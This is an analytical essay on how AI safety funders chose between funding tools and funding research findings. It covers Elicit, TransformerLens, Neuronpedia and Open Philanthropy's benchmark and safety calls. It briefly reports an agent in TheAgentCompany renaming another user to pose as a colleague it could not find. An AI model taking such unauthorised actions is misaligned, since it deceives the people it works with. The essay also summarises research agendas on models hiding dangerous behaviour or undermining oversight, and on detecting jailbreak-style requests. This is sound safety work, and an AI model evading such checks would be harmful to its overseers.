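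The tax filings give a rough idea of how far sales could replace grants. Ought's income from services rose from $4,000 in the year to February 2023 to $795,267 the following year, when the sale took place. That was about a third of its spending. The published figures don't show what it sold, so some of the income may not have come from Elicit's users. Ought's net assets also fell by $3.5 million more than that year's deficit, and the figures don't show why.

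A tool with paying customers and investors can survive if one foundation stops funding it or collapses, as the Future Fund did. But the company has to build what its customers will pay for, which is a disadvantage for a safety funder. For that reason, Ozzie Gooen did not turn his estimation tools into a business. Elicit's announcement listed Genentech and Novartis among its users' employers, and a drug company has little reason to pay for experiments on supervising advanced AI. Ought's stake in Elicit may eventually earn the charity money, but it doesn't give the original donors a share of the company or any direct say over the product.

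### Whether Elicit answered the original question

In its April 2022 plan, Ought set two goals for Elicit: to greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world, and to show that a powerful AI system could be built from steps people understand. There is a decent case that it made progress on both. Few research projects get 200,000 monthly users, and the users Ought surveyed or quoted reported saving an hour or two a week. Splitting a question about a paper into questions about its paragraphs is also a practical use of factored cognition. In 2022 Ought released a programming library and tutorial so that others could build systems the same way.

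Ought's ideas also spread. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky cited Ought's post on supervising process in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* Karnofsky said, however, that he had got the idea mainly from Christiano. By January 2025 it was also known as MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

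But popularity is poor evidence on the alignment question. People use Elicit because it saves them time, and they might be just as happy with a system whose reasoning nobody could inspect. Users could also check most of its small tasks by opening the paper. Ought had originally asked about work that no single person could check, including work by an expert trying to mislead them. The film-review experiment tested a simple version of this by having experts argue for false claims, but nothing equivalent happens in ordinary use of Elicit. Ought said in 2022 that it would probably run a formal trial of Elicit's usefulness at some point, but even a very good result would only have shown that the tool helped researchers.

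It is also unclear how much Elicit helped AI safety researchers in particular. When a commenter worried in 2022 that Elicit might speed up the development of dangerous AI, Ought replied that it expected the overall effect on risk to be good and would focus on supporting safety research, but admitted that it was "not doing this very well today".

Elicit therefore did more for Ought's broad mission of helping people think than for the research question that first attracted Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy made no further grants between January 2020 and July 2022, judging by the totals on the EA Forum's page about Ought. It may have been unimpressed by the experiments or uninterested in a literature tool, or Ought may not have needed the money, since it still had $3.8 million in net assets in February 2022.

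## TransformerLens and Neuronpedia: small grants for interpretability software

Ought built Elicit for anyone who reads research papers. TransformerLens and Neuronpedia have a much smaller audience, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what algorithms a trained AI model has learned. These researchers can usually tell within a day or two whether a piece of software helps them, so a funder who knows a few of them can get a decent opinion cheaply. The grants were small too. These are five of them:

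| Year | Funder and recipient | Amount | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Manifund (Austin Chen) to Neuronpedia | $2,500 | A comment with four reasons |
| 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund to Bryce Meyer | $50,000 | Almost none |
| 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund to Bryce Meyer | $90,000 | Almost none |
| 2025 | Manifund (Neel Nanda) to TransformerLens | $13,000 | A short comment |
| 2025 | Manifund (Neel Nanda) to Neuronpedia's parent organisation | $6,800 | One paragraph |

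Nearly all the public reasoning is about the three Manifund grants, although they total $22,300, less than a sixth of what the Long-Term Future Fund gave Meyer.

### What the two tools do

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which changes them. The numbers at each stage are called activations. TransformerLens is a free programming library that lets researchers record, edit, remove or replace activations while the model runs.

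Suppose a model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". A researcher can copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second. If the model then completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris", the copied activations probably carry the information about the city. The researcher can repeat this at other layers and words to trace how that information moves through the model.

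This shows where the model stores something, but interpreting a given set of activations is harder, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of components, using only a few at a time. Many of these components, called features, match ideas people recognise, such as words starting with "M" or phrases associated with northern England and Scotland.

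Those examples come from Joseph Bloom, a researcher who helped build both tools. In a progress report on Manifund's *Independent Researcher* page, he compared sparse autoencoders to DNA sequencing in cell biology.

Neuronpedia is a website that hosts millions of these features. Each feature has a page, called a dashboard, that shows the text that activates it most strongly and an AI-written guess at what it represents. Visitors can type in their own text to see which features activate. They can also turn a feature up or down, which is called steering, and see how the model's answers change.

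### Paying someone to maintain TransformerLens

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. In its documentation, Nanda recalls trying to do independent research and getting extremely frustrated with the free software available. There were good programs for using and training models, but very few for examining their insides. Nanda borrowed heavily from the design of Garcon, a private tool at Anthropic. In *Transformer Lens*, an early version of the documentation, Nanda added that the library should minimize the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result.

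The original design became hard to maintain. Contributors rewrote each type of model, or architecture, inside the library so that the same research code would work on every model. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) called this a beautiful design in theory. In practice, every new architecture took a lot of work, and any difference between the rewritten model and the original could cause bugs. Support fell behind the models that people wanted to study, and requests piled up. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) described the same two problems from outside the project and proposed another library as a solution.

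A finding about a 2019 model stays true, but a software library gets less useful every year if it can't load new models. A funder who wants the library to stay useful therefore has to keep paying for maintenance, which adds little that anyone would call new.

Bloom maintained the library for a while, then asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, to take over. Meyer wrote in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he started in April 2024 and that the role was part-time. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $50,000 in 2023 and $90,000 in 2024. The first grant evidently came before he was the main maintainer, so it may have paid for early contributions to the library or for something else, and the fund published no explanation that would settle which.

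The fund was making far more grants than in 2019, when its managers wrote pages about a note-taking app. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants from one period, worth $12.16 million. With that many grants, the managers understandably wrote only a line or two about most of them. But $140,000 is more than the fund gave Metaculus in 2019 and 2020 together, and outsiders can't tell whether the managers had compared TransformerLens with other libraries or how long they expected to keep funding it.

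By mid-2025 Meyer was rewriting the library to work with models in their original form. In his Manifund proposal, *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, he asked for $10,000 for two months of his own time and $3,000 for Fabian, a mentee who had been contributing for a year. With $30,000, he could manage the library until the end of 2025. Nanda, by then a Manifund regrantor and the head of an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had suggested that he apply. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page lists a $13,000 grant from him, exactly enough for the first two months. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year, so the rest presumably came from other donors.

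The comments under the proposal contain most of the public case for maintaining the library. Nanda gave three reasons for the grant: free research software speeds up people outside the big organisations, TransformerLens was popular, and Nanda had often heard complaints about the problem Meyer was solving. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Callum McDougall, who writes the interpretability material for ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, said the library had been invaluable in creating that material and that this kind of maintenance was neglected and difficult.

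This is better evidence than the 2019 forecasting grants had, because people were already using the software and could name its main fault. However, Nanda declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library and several of his projects would benefit from the rewrite, though not financially. McDougall had built a course on it. Both knew TransformerLens well enough to say it was useful, but they weren't neutral judges of whether researchers should switch to something else. Nobody in the thread asked about NNsight, a rival library that already ran models in their original form.

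The count of repositories can also overstate current use, since it includes projects that may have been finished or abandoned. TransformerLens' own gallery of research is weaker evidence of wide use. It lists eight main papers and posts, all from around 2023, before Meyer took over, and Nanda is an author of five of them.

Version 3 came out in April 2026, about nine months after the bridge grant. It keeps the original model and adds an adapter, a short piece of code that gives the model's parts standard names so that a researcher's code can find the same part in any model. Meyer counted 200 supported models in the previous version, and Larson puts the new figure at 9,000. Much of that increase comes from counting every model that shares an architecture. The number of architectures roughly doubled, from about two dozen when version 2 came out to 48. That is still a solid result for the money,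 and users can now add an architecture without rewriting a whole model.

Meyer needed to step back before the job was finished, so Jonah Larson, a former colleague he had introduced to the library, became the main maintainer in February 2026. Larson doesn't say why Meyer needed to step back. The funding Meyer had reported ran only to the end of December, which may or may not have been a factor. The library passed from Nanda to Bloom to Meyer to Larson in about four years, and at least the last two handovers depended on one person knowing another. The handovers have worked so far, but no funder seems to have planned for them.

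It is also unclear who would pay for a fifth maintainer. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor will offer early-stage funding and aim to help create new organisations. A library from 2022 that mainly needs someone to fix it doesn't fit those aims well. Larson's announcement doesn't mention funding, but it does mention a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft adapters for new architectures, which is meant to reduce the maintainers' work.

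TransformerLens also has more competition than when Nanda approved the grant. *vLLM-Lens*, a library from April 2026, ran 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single chip in the benchmarks published with it, though it was less flexible. Neuronpedia's developers, who were among the users Ali had listed, have moved the site's production work to other software. Perhaps TransformerLens will last mainly as a library for teaching and quick experiments on small models, which is close to what Nanda originally wanted.

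### A retroactive $2,500 for a game

Neuronpedia started as a game that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded several apps, built in the summer of 2023. Players read text that activated a neuron in GPT-2, a small language model, and tried to explain what the neuron was detecting. Lin hoped to collect explanations for researchers and to interest the public in AI safety.

In July 2023 Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, gave Lin $2,500 from Chen's regrantor budget and explained the decision in a comment on the project's Manifund page. Most of the reasons were about Lin and the website. Chen felt more confident judging web apps than almost anything else, and thought this one was polished and had a good interface for a complicated idea. Lin had a long record of releasing useful apps and had built a working demo before asking for money, and Chen wanted people like that to work on AI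 safety.

Chen had an "even weaker sense of whether this will ultimately be useful for technical AI safety" than of whether the game would become popular, and asked Manifund's technical regrantors to comment. The closest reply came from Anton Makiievskyi, who had enjoyed the game but couldn't see how naming neurons would help with safety. Makiievskyi asked whether the network could write the explanations itself, and if not, how anyone would score the players' attempts.

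Lin admitted to being no expert in interpretability. Lin said GPT-4 was already writing explanations, but they weren't very good, so the site asked people to help. A program from OpenAI scored each explanation by using it to predict when the neuron would respond, then comparing the prediction with the neuron's actual response. On safety, Lin said researchers might one day find the neurons behind violent behaviour in a larger model and weaken them, but acknowledged that this could damage something else.

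The players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). But Makiievskyi had raised a problem of scale that better players couldn't fix. Neuronpedia later set out to explain 40 million features in a single project. If 10,000 explanations took about half a year, 40 million would have taken the players around 2,000 years. AI models now write the explanations, as Makiievskyi had suggested they might.

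The retroactive grant paid for work already done, which removed the risk that Lin would never finish the website but not the risk that nobody would need it. Chen estimated that three or four weeks of similar-quality engineering would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000, so Manifund paid between an eighth and a quarter of the market price. Meyer's later request for TransformerLens, at $5,000 a month, was also far below Chen's estimate of what good engineers cost. Both tools were cheap for funders largely because experienced people accepted much less than they could have earned elsewhere, which funders can't count on for long.

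### From game to research platform

In the same month as the Neuronpedia grant, Manifund's regrantors gave Bloom $25,000 for six months of interpretability research. He had proposed to study small models trained to act in simple simulated worlds. After a few months he told his funders that the work was going slowly and that he couldn't claim to have advanced the field much. Two of them agreed that he could switch to sparse autoencoders. He wrote his own software for training them and later released it as SAELens, which has probably mattered more than the grant's research findings.

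Bloom and Lin then put about 295,000 of Bloom's features on Neuronpedia. At Bloom's suggestion, Lin dropped the game in early 2024 and turned the site into a research platform. They modelled it on the shared databases biologists use for genes and proteins. By then Lin had used up the earlier funding, including a $25,000 grant that had followed Chen's, and was paying for the site himself.

Lin asked for $250,000 on Manifund to run the new platform for a year. The budget included $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and another $3,000 a month for contractors. Taxes were the largest item at $90,000, and taxes and Lin's living costs together came to at least $150,000. Most of the money would therefore pay for the time of Lin, who was doing all of the programming, design, repairs and fundraising and working 70 or more hours a week. Lin also promised two technical notes, each with three case studies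 of how the site had sped up research.

The Long-Term Future Fund soon funded Neuronpedia, and Lin eventually closed the Manifund request as out of date. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* names three other early funders: OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By late 2024 Lin and Bloom had formed Decode Research to run Neuronpedia and SAELens. *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a funding proposal from around that time by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, put the money raised through Decode and associated projects at more than $500,000, or 200 times Chen's grant. Neuronpedia now also lists Open Philanthropy and Anthropic as supporters.

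Chen has since called the grant "one of my most prescient". Chen was right about Lin, but hardly about the game, which Lin abandoned within a year. The site might never have become a research platform if Bloom had been studying something else. Manifund picked the grant as one of its best after seeing how its early grants turned out, with help from an AI model that ranked them. Any funder who makes enough small grants to talented engineers will have a few successes like this, and the grants to good engineers whose projects went nowhere would be more informative.

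Judging the builder made sense for a grant of $2,500. Chen had expertise in web apps but little in interpretability, and spending days investigating the safety value of such a cheap project would have been wasteful. The method works less well for larger grants, because a regrantor who can't tell whether researchers need a tool may keep paying a brilliant engineer to improve the wrong one. The first risk Lin listed in the $250,000 request was not getting enough blunt feedback from researchers.

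Nanda was in a better position to give that feedback. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda praised Lin's engineering as warmly as Chen had but worried that Curt Tigges, the team member with the main research background, was leaving. The $6,800 grant supported David Chanin, and Nanda admired his earlier research on the flaws of sparse autoencoders. Most of the argument was again about people, but Nanda knew which skill the team was missing.

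In the other recorded Manifund proposal, Decode sought a grant that it expected to spend entirely on computing power. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) had released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Decode proposed to make 40 million dashboards for the autoencoders' features, each with an AI-written explanation, and had already finished about a fifth of them.

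Nanda commented on the Manifund page that he had suggested this application too and expected to fund at least part of it. The only reason he gave was that Decode did great work. Chen agreed but found the writeup sparse and asked the team to publish the data and link to it. Lin had held back details in case Google DeepMind wanted them private. He apologised and added more.

The grant was low-risk in one sense, since Decode knew how to make the pages and what they would cost. But nobody in the thread discussed how many researchers would look at them, or whether Google, whose models they described, might pay. Nanda also didn't mention leading Google's interpretability team in the comment, although the role is listed on Nanda's Manifund profile. The public list of Nanda's grants has no entry that clearly matches the project, so it isn't certain that Nanda funded it. The pages do seem to exist.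 By March 2025 Neuronpedia held more than 60 million features and similar items, with more than 50 million explanations.

### When researchers lowered their hopes for sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Nanda's own team published disappointing results about sparse autoencoders, the method that most of Neuronpedia's pages depended on. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on a practical task, recognising when a user is asking an AI model for something harmful. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies a model's activations by different weights and adds them up to give a yes-or-no answer. Researchers find the weights from labelled examples.

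The team trained its detectors on 4,046 requests. Some of the harmful ones had extra text designed to get past a model's safeguards, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a prompt that quotes a dangerous request but asks only how many words it contains. The researchers tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, with tricks that hadn't appeared in training. They hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful features would handle these unfamiliar examples better than a probe that could pick up any accidental pattern.

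Detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which were almost perfect even on new examples. A detector that used a single feature couldn't even fit the training data. One that used about 20 features handled familiar examples well but did clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It still saw some use for them, because they had helped the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, which a probe could have exploited. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could do this kind of checking too. *Takeaways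 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a good alternative.

These results should count for a lot, partly because the people who reported them had wanted the method to succeed. The two papers aren't fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. The experiments also covered particular uses, and a method that is poor at detecting harmful requests can still be good for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for, which is where Smith and colleagues thought sparse autoencoders were most likely to help.

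This was an obvious fear for a funder who had paid for 40 million pages about sparse autoencoders. But both tools survived, and the same people kept supporting them. Nanda's grant for SAELens came after the negative results. In December 2025 Nanda's team released a larger set of sparse autoencoders and related networks for the Gemma 3 models, again with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presented the release as a way to speed up safety research. The company's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, written for other researchers, acknowledged that the team had moved its own basic research elsewhere but hoped the community would still find the networks useful.

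The team's decision that improving sparse autoencoders was no longer the best use of its time was a judgement about the next year of research, and existing tools can remain useful after researchers lose interest in improving the method. The tools also helped critics of the method. Smith and colleagues used Neuronpedia to show that when someone types in an arbitrary sentence, the features that respond don't seem to correspond perfectly to clear explanations. Neuronpedia also hosts data from AxBench, a Stanford benchmark whose subtitle states that simple methods outperform sparse autoencoders.

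Neuronpedia had also started to depend less on one method. Lin added AxBench, which let users search for "concepts" that don't come from sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia's first project with Anthropic, in June 2025, was on tracing the steps by which a model reaches an answer, according to the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*. In 2026 Neuronpedia added Anthropic's method for turning activations into readable sentences, and tools for exploring a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words. OpenAI and Fudan University's OpenMOSS team have also published work on the site.

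Lin saw this risk in the first Manifund discussion, in 2023, and agreed that researchers might stop studying single neurons and that the site would have to adapt. Neuronpedia has since moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders and then to several methods at once. Lin could reuse much of the search, hosting and display software each time, and unrestricted grants left Lin free to change direction. Money for one batch of data is less flexible. The 40 million pages describe Gemma 2, and ARENA planned to replace the 2024 networks with the new ones in its teaching material less than two years after their release. SAELens is more exposed to such changes than Neuronpedia or TransformerLens, because its whole purpose is training and using sparse autoencoders. TransformerLens hardly depends on them, since Meyer moved that code to SAELens in 2024.

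How much Neuronpedia improved interpretability research is harder to judge. The laboratories keep choosing it to display their work, which is a good sign, since they could afford to build their own websites. But the site's public figures mostly measure how much it holds. They don't show how many researchers rely on it or which results they would have missed without it. The six case studies that Lin proposed in 2024 would have been more useful to a funder than more feature counts.

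The price of such tools has also fallen since Chen valued a few weeks of Lin's work at up to $20,000. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, wrote that with the latest AI models, building an interpretability tool often takes a few dollars and a well-written prompt. A polished demo is therefore much weaker evidence of a builder's ability than it was in 2023. Builders still need computing power and still have to make sure that the software is right. When Neuronpedia's team replaced the engine that runs its models in August 2026, it checked the outputs for more than 50 models against other interpretability software. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reported that the checks found several errors in the other programs' results. A researcher using one of those programs could have unknowingly published a false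 finding.

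## What Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals asked for

Chen and Nanda mostly chose among people who came to them or whom they had encouraged to apply. Open Philanthropy, which had far more money, also published descriptions of work it wanted and invited anyone to submit a proposal. Three of these calls, all from before it became Coefficient Giving, are relevant to the choice between funding tools and funding findings.

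| Call | Size of each grant | Total | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for AI agents (November 2023) | $300,000 to $3 million | $25 million awarded | Sets of realistic tasks, with first scores |
| Capability evaluations (early 2025) | $200,000 to $5 million | Not published | Harder benchmarks, research on testing, shared infrastructure |
| Technical AI safety (early 2025) | $50,000 to $5 million | About $40 million planned | Research in 21 areas |

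The first call would pay only for tools. The third, little more than a year later, asked mostly for research results.

### Benchmarks meant to settle an argument

In 2023 experts disagreed widely about AI agents, programs that let a language model act over many steps, for example by running code or using a web browser. According to *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, slides on the benchmark call and a companion call, some people expected agents to automate most remote jobs within a few years, while others considered language models a parlor trick.

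Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks couldn't settle disagreements about AI's risks. Most tested answers to self-contained questions. The few that tested agents mostly used games or small web errands, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of whether an agent could do a difficult job. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, sceptical and worried experts made the same predictions about scores on existing benchmarks but still disagreed widely about the risks.

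Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would make a sceptic take mass automation or catastrophe more seriously, and a low score would reassure someone who feared both. It hoped policymakers could then rely on something closer to a consensus. A testing tool suited this purpose better than a study of the AI agents available in 2023, which would soon have been out of date.

The call had three priorities. The first was construct validity, which is how closely a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Here that was the likely effect of agents on the real world, so tasks from actual professions were much more likely to get funding than games. The second was that the hardest tasks should be consequential, which in practice meant taking a typical human expert a few hours or more. The third was a continuous scale, so that scores would rise gradually as models improved. Scores on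 several earlier benchmarks had jumped from below 10 percent to above 50, giving little warning. Open Philanthropy said it wasn't sure how to prevent such jumps, but suggested partial credit and a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

Open Philanthropy cared more about how well a benchmark measured than about how many people could use it. It would accept human graders, results that varied between runs, tasks that cost thousands of dollars to run, and benchmarks with ten or twenty tasks instead of hundreds. Few outside groups can afford to run a benchmark like that.

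The benchmark call required applicants to deliver scores for at least one agent along with the tasks, so every grant would also fund a finding. It excluded broader studies of AI's effects, such as randomised trials of whether a coding assistant helps programmers, which belonged to a companion call. Coefficient Giving lists the companion call as closing in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, less than a tenth of what the benchmark call had awarded when it closed that July. This is the clearest case of Open Philanthropy spending more on tools than on findings about the same question. But the gap probably overstates its preference for tools, because realistic tasks are expensive to build and Open Philanthropy told applicants who fitted both calls to choose the benchmark one.

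A good benchmark can also help the companies whose products it measures, by showing them what to fix. Open Philanthropy considered this a real risk but thought the benefits outweighed it. The concern was plausible because some of the money went to professors who were also developing agents. One of them, Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton, led a software-engineering benchmark that received $1,045,620.

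The call also pointed applicants to free example tasks, software and a standard task format from METR, an independent group that tests AI models. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, was married to Paul Christiano, and that METR had started inside an organisation he founded. The recommendation was still sensible, since a shared format lets one group run another's tasks without rewriting them.

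### Two of the benchmarks it paid for

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) is a benchmark of 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The competitions recorded how long it took the first human team to solve each task, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times gave the benchmark a difficulty scale that didn't depend on its builders' opinions.

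The researchers divided each task into questions so that agents could earn partial credit. In one task, a website's files contain a working username and password, and a programming mistake lets an intruder get past the one-time passcode. The agent has to say which file contains the login details, which file contains the mistake, what the mistake is, how to exploit it and what the flag is. In one run, an agent using GPT-4o named the wrong file for the mistake but answered the other four questions correctly, and scored four fifths.

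Zhang and colleagues tested eight models. Without the guiding questions, even the best solved only tasks that had taken human teams 11 minutes or less. Models so had plenty of room to improve on the benchmark, which its builders intended "to remain relevant for years to come".

Cybench was useful for comparing strong models for about 20 months. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model had solved the Cybench challenges on every attempt, as had Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic considered the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish one strong model from another.

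Saturation doesn't make the grant a failure. According to *Capability evaluations are not on track*, Coefficient Giving's early-2025 call, British and American government institutes used Cybench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. A perfect score is also informative because the hardest task took the first successful team a whole day. But even a perfect score doesn't settle the argument the call was meant to settle, because a sceptic can reply that competition puzzles are built to have solutions. Coefficient Giving also pointed out that Cybench tested a precursor of catastrophic cyber capabilities and didn't directly test whether a model could find the most valuable unknown flaws in real software.

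The second benchmark is closer to the call's original interest in ordinary jobs. Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a project led by Graham Neubig on the web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, a simulated software company with its own code repository, shared files, project planner and chat system. Language models play the agent's colleagues. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours building its 175 tasks, some of which took more than ten hours each to design and check.

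Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points. An agent's score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × S,

where S is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three of four points scores 0.375, and one that earns all four scores 1. The last point is therefore worth five times as much as each of the others. That makes sense for office work, where a nearly finished task may be useless, but it makes the scale less continuous than Open Philanthropy had wanted.

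The best agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 percent of the tasks, scored 39.3 percent with partial credit, and cost about $4 per task. Agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial work that most people would find easier. In one of the odd failures, an agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask, so it renamed another user to that colleague's name.

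Xu and colleagues kept the tasks fairly straightforward so that software could grade them, and they lacked the resources to measure how well human professionals would perform. Open Philanthropy had offered to pay for benchmarks that were awkward to run and needed human graders, but this team chose one that other groups could run and reproduce. Academics have good reason to make that choice, because they earn recognition when other people use their benchmarks.

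*TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes a later benchmark that other developers built on TheAgentCompany's simulated company. They wanted to test agents that can call a very large number of specialised functions, and they chose TheAgentCompany because its four services offered more possible actions than other benchmarks and resembled real work more closely. Without it, they would have had to build such a company themselves or settle for a simpler one.

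TheAgentCompany seems to have no published 2026 score, but the 30 percent figure is probably out of date. On WorkBench, a separate office benchmark that the call didn't fund, GPT-4 completed 43 percent of tasks in 2024. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 98 percent in June 2026. The share of tasks with harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26 percent to 1.9 percent. The newer models ran on a corrected version of the benchmark, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that today's best agents would do far better at TheAgentCompany than the ones Xu and colleagues tested.

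### Harder tests and shared infrastructure

By early 2025, the main reason for funding benchmarks had changed. AI companies had begun to promise specific precautions, such as pausing training, if their models reached certain levels of capability. Those promises depend on tests that can detect when a model has reached those levels, and Open Philanthropy worried that the available tests weren't good enough. It invited proposals from academics, nonprofits, companies and independent researchers until April 1.

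The new call kept construct validity as a criterion but made several others stricter. Benchmarks now had to measure abilities directly relevant to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, hacking or undermining human oversight. Suitable tasks would probably challenge the world's best experts for days, whereas the 2023 call had asked for tasks that would take a typical expert a few hours. A continuous scale had been one of the three priorities in 2023 but was now only a bonus. The new call probably emphasized difficulty because of the progress models had made on existing benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they had gone from under 2 percent at its release to 25 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of the five categories of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark that the 2023 call had funded.

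The call also covered better access for outside testers and research on how to test models. In the access section, Open Philanthropy requested infrastructure, such as additions to Inspect, a free program from the UK's AI Safety Institute for running evaluations. These included realistic test environments, automatic grading tools and versions of existing evaluations that would run on Inspect. This was the closest any of the three calls came to paying for the upkeep of shared software. Open Philanthropy also sought ways to check a company's model without seeing the model, and perhaps without the company seeing the test.

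### Counting the requests in the technical call

Open Philanthropy (2025) published a long guide to the 21 areas in its technical AI safety call, with example projects for 18 of them. Counting these projects shows roughly what it hoped to receive. In the count below, a project is a request for a tool if applicants were asked to build a benchmark, dataset, evaluation or program that others could reuse. New ways of training, designing or monitoring models count as techniques, and experimental results, explanations, theories and arguments count as findings.

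| What the example project asks for | Number |
|---|---|
| A finding | 68 |
| A technique | 22 |
| A tool | 8 |
| Unclear (only a link to someone else's idea) | 3 |

The total of 101 fits Open Philanthropy's description of "approximately a hundred" examples, though another reader might divide some of the longer entries differently. Two of the eight tool requests are borderline. One includes a new test as an alternative to studying the existing ones, and the other is for extending an earlier evaluation. Even under a broader definition that included four projects to build models on which other researchers could try out their methods, tools would make up only about 12 percent of the list.

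The areas are even more lopsided, since only one of the 21 has a tool as its main product. In that area, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks that show whether interpretability methods work, because researchers in the field had never agreed on how to measure progress. A similar problem prompted the 2023 call, but this area wasn't among Open Philanthropy's favourites.

Elsewhere the guide mostly treats tools as things applicants would use or produce during their research. It asks people who apply interpretability to practical problems to turn their measurements into reusable benchmarks where feasible, and suggests comparing new techniques on an existing benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Seven of the 21 areas concern the inner workings of models, but none of the example projects calls for software like TransformerLens or Neuronpedia.

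The evaluations call was open at the same time, and the guide refers readers to it, so Open Philanthropy may have expected people who wanted to build tests to apply there. That would explain why the guide includes few benchmarks, but not why it omits interpretability software, which the evaluations call also omits.

### Favourites, high bars and the case for impact

Open Philanthropy starred eight areas it was especially eager to fund. Most concerned AI models that pursue the wrong goals, openly or secretly, and ways to detect or prevent this. Two of the six clear requests for tools fell within the starred areas, since one of those areas included new tests of harmful behaviour. On its page for the call, Coefficient Giving warned that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and wasn't meant as an objective ranking.

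Open Philanthropy set a high bar for proposals in three areas: models designed from scratch to be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to making superintelligence safe. It thought the first two had attracted more interest than their chances of success justified, and that the third had not made clear progress. It also admitted that it might lack the expertise to recognise a useful proposal in any of them. The Long-Term Future Fund had been more willing in 2019 to back theoretical work that was hard to assess. As a compromise for new approaches to superintelligence safety, Open Philanthropy offered planning grants, which would pay someone for three or six months to develop an idea into a full proposal.

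Applicants could ask for five kinds of grant. The simplest covered research expenses, such as computing power or API credits, which pay for access to a company's AI model. Others funded a single project, usually for six months to two years, or helped a professor start a laboratory. Open Philanthropy would also give general support to an existing research organisation or pay for a new one. It scrutinised new organisations more closely and held them to a higher standard, although it later sought them out in a 2026 call for founders.

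None of these categories quite fits the upkeep of a free software library such as TransformerLens, because upkeep doesn't end after two years. General support would suit a tool better, if the tool belonged to an organisation that qualified.

The first application was only 300 words long and didn't need an elaborate account of the work's impact. Open Philanthropy said it might later ask applicants to connect their work to either the concern that AI agents with roughly human abilities might develop goals their developers hadn't intended, or the concern that current safety methods might stop working on much more capable systems. Some areas required more. Anyone studying whether models can hide dangerous behaviour had to explain how the experiment related to that worry, and anyone with a new approach to superintelligence had to explain how it would reduce risk if everything worked.

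The guide has no criterion for how many other researchers would use the result. An experimenter could link a finding to one of the two concerns in one sentence, while a toolmaker would usually have to argue that other people's future work would matter and that the tool would improve it. That argument is harder to fit into 300 words and harder for an evaluator to check.

### How a call shapes its applications

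The wording of the technical call probably encouraged papers. In the area on models' motives, all six example projects are questions, such as whether a model has goals that persist from one prompt to the next, and researchers normally answer such questions with papers. A researcher could propose a dataset instead, but would have to persuade Open Philanthropy that it needed one.

In its 2023 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy described what a benchmark had to contain and which qualities mattered most when they conflicted. Applicants therefore didn't have to argue that a tool was worth building, and Open Philanthropy could compare their proposals against a common standard.

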